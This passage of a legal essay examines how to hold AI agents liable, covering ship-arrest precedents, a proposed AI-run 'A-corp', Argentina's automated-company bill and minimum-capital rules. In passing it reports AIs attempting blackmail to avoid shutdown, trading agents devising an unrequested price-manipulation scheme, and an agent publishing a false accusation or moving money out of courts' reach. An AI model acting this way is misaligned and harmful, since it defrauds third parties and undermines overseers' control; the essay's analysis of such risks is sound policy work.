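American courts have taken this idea furthest by treating the ship as a wrongdoer in its own right. In *The China* (1868), the US Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision that was the fault of a pilot the law required it to take aboard. The court later decided that a shipowner was not personally liable for such a pilot, so in these cases the ship can owe money that its owner does not. English judges now see suing the ship mainly as a way to bring its owner to court.

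If the owner doesn't appear in court, the claimant can get no more than the ship is worth, and a wreck may be worth nothing. Seizing the ship works as a remedy because most ships are valuable and have to call at ports. To copy this remedy for an AI agent, lawmakers would first have to give the agent something a court can seize.

### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues make the most developed proposal. They imagine a household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its Wi-Fi. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the change.

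Thin identity, the link between an AI's act and a human principal, would give the FBI someone to question. Arbel and colleagues think the law also needs "thick" identity, the ability to pick out a lasting AI actor with stable, coherent goals of its own. They argue as follows:

1. Agents pursue a task as they understand it and make many decisions that no human reviews. In one experiment, stock-trading agents developed a scheme to inflate a share's price and then sell, although nobody had asked for it.
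2. Even a careful owner often cannot predict or prevent such acts, because checking every decision would cost more than the agent saves. A law that penalized only owners would be like one that could punish Walmart for an employee's murders but not the employee.
3. A capable agent will avoid an act if the penalty would set back its own goals. The agent needs goals for this to work, but not consciousness.
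4. A penalty deters only if it falls on the agent that misbehaved, so the law must be able to tell agents apart.

The fourth step is difficult because an AI has no body. Copies may share a goal or work against each other, and a single conversation can move between chips on different continents. Arbel and colleagues therefore attach identity to property instead of to specific software.

### The A-corp

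The proposed entity is an "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AIs would run. Like any company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are and publicly record any change of ownership, which would provide thin identity.

The government would issue each A-corp a secure digital key. An AI manager with the key could spend the company's money and give other agents narrower permissions, such as ordering goods but not paying for them.

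Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop without further help from the law. An agent needs money and computing power, whatever its goal. If the A-corp holds these, the AI manager has a strong reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, because an unreliable helper could empty the account or provoke a lawsuit. A-corps that choose unreliable helpers will run out of money and close. The authors expect the survivors to behave like single agents with coherent goals and to respond to the threat of damages as other companies do.

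This prediction is the weakest part of the proposal, because human companies can last for decades with departments that work against each other. But the rival can collect even if the A-corp's AIs disagree, provided the A-corp has money and the law makes it pay for what they do. Thick identity therefore matters much more for deterring agents than for compensating their victims.

Deterrence also depends on the kind of agent. The importer's purchasing agent may begin every job from the same instructions, with no savings and no memory of last month's lawsuit. A penalty would change its behavior only if someone told it about the penalty and it had some reason to care. An agent that wants to keep its resources would have a reason, but safety researchers usually regard that trait as dangerous. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge this and cite experiments in which AIs attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown.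 They reply that the same trait gives the law leverage over the agent. That is true, but the trait could also lead an AI manager to move money out of a court's reach.

Under the proposal, an act is legally the A-corp's only if the agent uses its digital key. This works for contracts, because a seller can refuse to deal with an agent that does not show its key, but it works badly for wrongs against strangers, because an agent can publish a false accusation without signing it. A court could also hold the A-corp liable for unsigned acts, but the victim would then have to trace the accusation by other means, as Scott Shambaugh had to.

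### Argentina's automated companies

On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill to replace its 1972 companies law. According to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the Argentine law firm Marval, the bill would let a company do business through AI agents without any employees if its name included the word "Automated". El Cronista reported that existing Argentine law does not allow a company without people behind it.

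As drafted, the bill made the company liable, with its own assets, for harm its AI agents caused. Article 14 also required the company's charter to state that it was automated. Arbel and his co-authors approve of the liability rule but consider the rest "a label, not a leash". In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they object that the bill has no system of keys and does not require owners to identify themselves, so a victim may be unable to tell which company's agent did the damage.

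Other parts of the bill could make this worse. Marval reports that one person could set up a single-member company of any type, and that such companies could own one another, so an owner could easily put several between themselves and the agent. The bill would also bar public registries from issuing rules that restrict the law or add conditions to it, so a registry probably could not require the missing disclosure on its own initiative.

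The minister behind the bill, Federico Sturzenegger, defended it before a Senate committee on 24 June. The committee ended the session without a report, and senators had doubts about liability, state control and money laundering (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The committee took the bill up again in August. Its vice-chair, Senator Daniel Bensusán, warned that if an AI company did harm, there would be nobody to answer for it (La Arena, 2026, *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA*).

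On 19 August the government reversed its position, and Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need a responsible person, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). The government had not yet settled the wording, the committee still had speakers to hear, and the full Senate was not due to vote before the second week of September.

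Bullrich spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but also suggested that the management body should include at least one *legal* person competent to control automated systems, which could be another company. If the final text accepts a company without requiring a human or adequate funds behind it, an owner could satisfy the law with a second empty company. If it requires a human with the power to stop the agents, Argentina's law will create a role close to that of a ship's master.

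### Personhood as a tool

Supporters of the A-corp argue on practical grounds that the law already treats companies as persons because this is a convenient way to hold property and settle claims. The A-corp would not make an AI a person in the moral sense. Leibo and colleagues similarly argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and that a legislature can assign only the useful ones. For example, it could allow an entity to be sued without letting it vote or marry.

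Legal systems descended from Roman law have particular difficulty here because they divide the world into persons and things. Ramos-Zaga (2026), in *Agentes basados en IA con capacidad ejecutiva autónoma*, examines whether that division still suits AI agents, which are legally things but can carry out transactions by themselves. An entity like the A-corp avoids the problem because the company is the person and the software remains a thing.

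Brakel (2026) argues against AI personhood in *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank. He fears that AI systems with free-speech rights could flood public debate, and that voting would lose its meaning if one voter could copy itself a million times. These objections apply mainly to full personhood. He accepts that companies and rivers have a narrower kind, which he thinks stops well short of free speech.

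In the United States that line is less secure than Brakel suggests. The Supreme Court held in *Citizens United* (2010) that the government could not limit companies' independent spending on elections, and an A-corp would presumably claim the same right. This gives some force to a warning Brakel quotes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, that companies with no humans in them could become the most successful in the world, lobby politicians and take people to court.

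Arbel and his co-authors argue in reply to Harari on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that AI agents are entering the economy anyway, so the choice is between anonymous agents and agents with names and assets the law can reach. But a third option, a register of named operators, would also end anonymity, and it would not create companies that AIs run. The A-corp therefore has to offer victims something that a named operator does not.

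### The nearly empty company

Brakel's most serious objection is that an AI entity would be a liability shield. A firm could set one up, let it take risks the firm would not take in its own name, and let it fail when something went wrong. The owner of an A-corp that earned $10,000 a month could withdraw the profits every month and leave $5,000 in the account. A firm can also shield itself by putting a single ship in a separate company, but it cannot take the ship out of the company and still have the company sail it.

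An empty company is also hard to deter. Suppose a false accusation would save an A-corp $15,000 on a purchase and cost the rival $100,000, and that the rival has an even chance of tracing it. The A-corp can't lose more than it has, so:

Expected penalty = chance of being traced × the smaller of the damage and the A-corp's assets

With $100,000 in the account, the expected penalty is $50,000, and the accusation would lose money on average. With $20,000, the expected penalty falls to $10,000, and the accusation becomes profitable. The break-even balance is $30,000. A reserve just above that would deter the AI manager in this example if it cares only about money, but the rival would still bear most of its loss.

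The obvious remedy is to require minimum capital or insurance in proportion to what the agent is allowed to do. The money should be in an account that the AI manager cannot draw on, because an agent can transfer its whole balance before a judge has read the claim against it, whereas a ship needs hours or days to leave port.

If the minimum were fixed for each company, a business could limit what victims can recover by splitting itself into many companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian sued after being hit by a taxi whose corporate owner had two cabs and $10,000 of insurance, the legal minimum. He alleged that Carlton, a shareholder, had divided his fleet among ten such companies. New York's highest court would not let him sue Carlton personally on those facts alone. A software company could similarly create a separate A-corp for each of its 1,000 customers and put $5,000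 in each. The importer's rival could then reach only $5,000 of the $5 million set aside.

Courts can sometimes ignore the separation between a company and its owners (piercing the veil), but they usually want evidence of abuse. Shipping has a more predictable rule. In many countries a claimant can arrest another ship that belongs to the same owner, and South Africa extends this to ships of different companies under common control. A law on A-corps could similarly let victims claim against every A-corp with the same owner. This would work only if the register showed who the real owners were, which Arbel and colleagues found missing from Argentina's bill.

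The law would also have to decide who gets paid first. A lender with security over an ordinary company's bank account is paid before someone the company has injured. If the A-corp had borrowed against its whole balance, the rival could win its case and collect nothing. Copying the maritime lien would put the rival ahead of the lender, which would give lenders a reason to check how the agent behaved.

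### Nobody to punish

An A-corp can pay a fine, but it has nobody to send to prison. Brakel doubts that taking money from an AI system is like fining a person, or that threatening to switch it off is like threatening a person with prison. Arbel and colleagues don't need the resemblance to be close, because they care only whether the penalty changes what the agent does. Their answer is reasonable for ordinary damages but poor when someone has been badly hurt and the public expects a person to explain what happened, because an AI manager's explanation would carry little weight.

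Rajagopalan's point that legal persons have always acted through human officeholders is strongest here. An A-corp would have human owners, but owning it would not make them officeholders. A shareholder normally has no duty to supervise the business and may know nothing about it.

Brakel adds, correctly, that personhood moves responsibility away from the companies that build AI. If the software company collects rent while the A-corp pays for the accidents, the software company has less reason to switch off an unnecessary publishing tool. But Brakel overstates how well present law protects victims when he says these companies are "on the hook" today, since the rival would first have to prove that one of them was careless.

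Under Arbel and colleagues' proposal, an A-corp's owners could still be responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented. A legislature that adopted the A-corp should write this rule into the statute, because many owners choose a company mainly because they risk only what they put in. It should also extend the rule to the software company when a customer is the registered owner. Otherwise the software company could write the agent's instructions but avoid responsibility by leaving the importer to own the A-corp.

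Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, would ban businesses run by algorithms because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime. A ban would at least keep them off the register, but Arbel and colleagues note his concern that such businesses could move to the least regulated country. Arbel and colleagues would respond by controlling access to American markets and computing power, and a ban would need the same controls to work.

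### When the A-corp pays the rival better

Suppose the software company had put the importer's agent in an A-corp holding $60,000, and the accusation cost the rival $100,000. For the table, also suppose the rival can trace the post, no other creditor comes first, and the A-corp must pay for what its AIs do even if no human was careless. The named operator is the software company, which pays only if it was careless.

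| What happened | Named operator | A-corp, owner protected | A-corp, careless owner also liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software company was careless and can pay | $100,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| It was careful | Nothing | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| It was careless but is bankrupt | Nothing | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| It was careless, can pay, and had emptied the A-corp | $100,000 | Nothing | $100,000 |

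The A-corp works best when the software company was careful or has no money. If the company was careless and has money, an A-corp that shields it from liability leaves the rival worse off than a named-operator rule would. Making careless owners liable as well removes this disadvantage.

If the named operator had to carry insurance and pay without proof of carelessness, the rival would receive the full $100,000 in all four cases, provided the policy was large enough and still in force. Such an operator would therefore give the rival most of what the A-corp offers, without anyone having to decide whether an AI should run a company.

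The A-corp could help the importer more directly with the second agent. If that agent had belonged to an A-corp, the importer's agent could have checked its key, its owner and its reserve before hiring it. After the fraud, the importer could have asked a court to freeze whatever was left. This would not have helped if the forger was a human using a stolen bank account.

An A-corp has a clearer advantage when an agent outlives its owner. A dead operator's insurance lapses when nobody renews it, but an A-corp could keep paying premiums from its own earnings, and the rival could sue it by name. For a purchasing agent, it would be simpler to require a human to confirm every month that they are still responsible, and to stop the agent's payments if nobody does. Stopping payments is harder to justify if the agent runs something people depend on, such as a clinic's appointments. A court could then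 keep the A-corp going under a human administrator, much as it can for an insolvent company, until somebody took it over or safely closed it.
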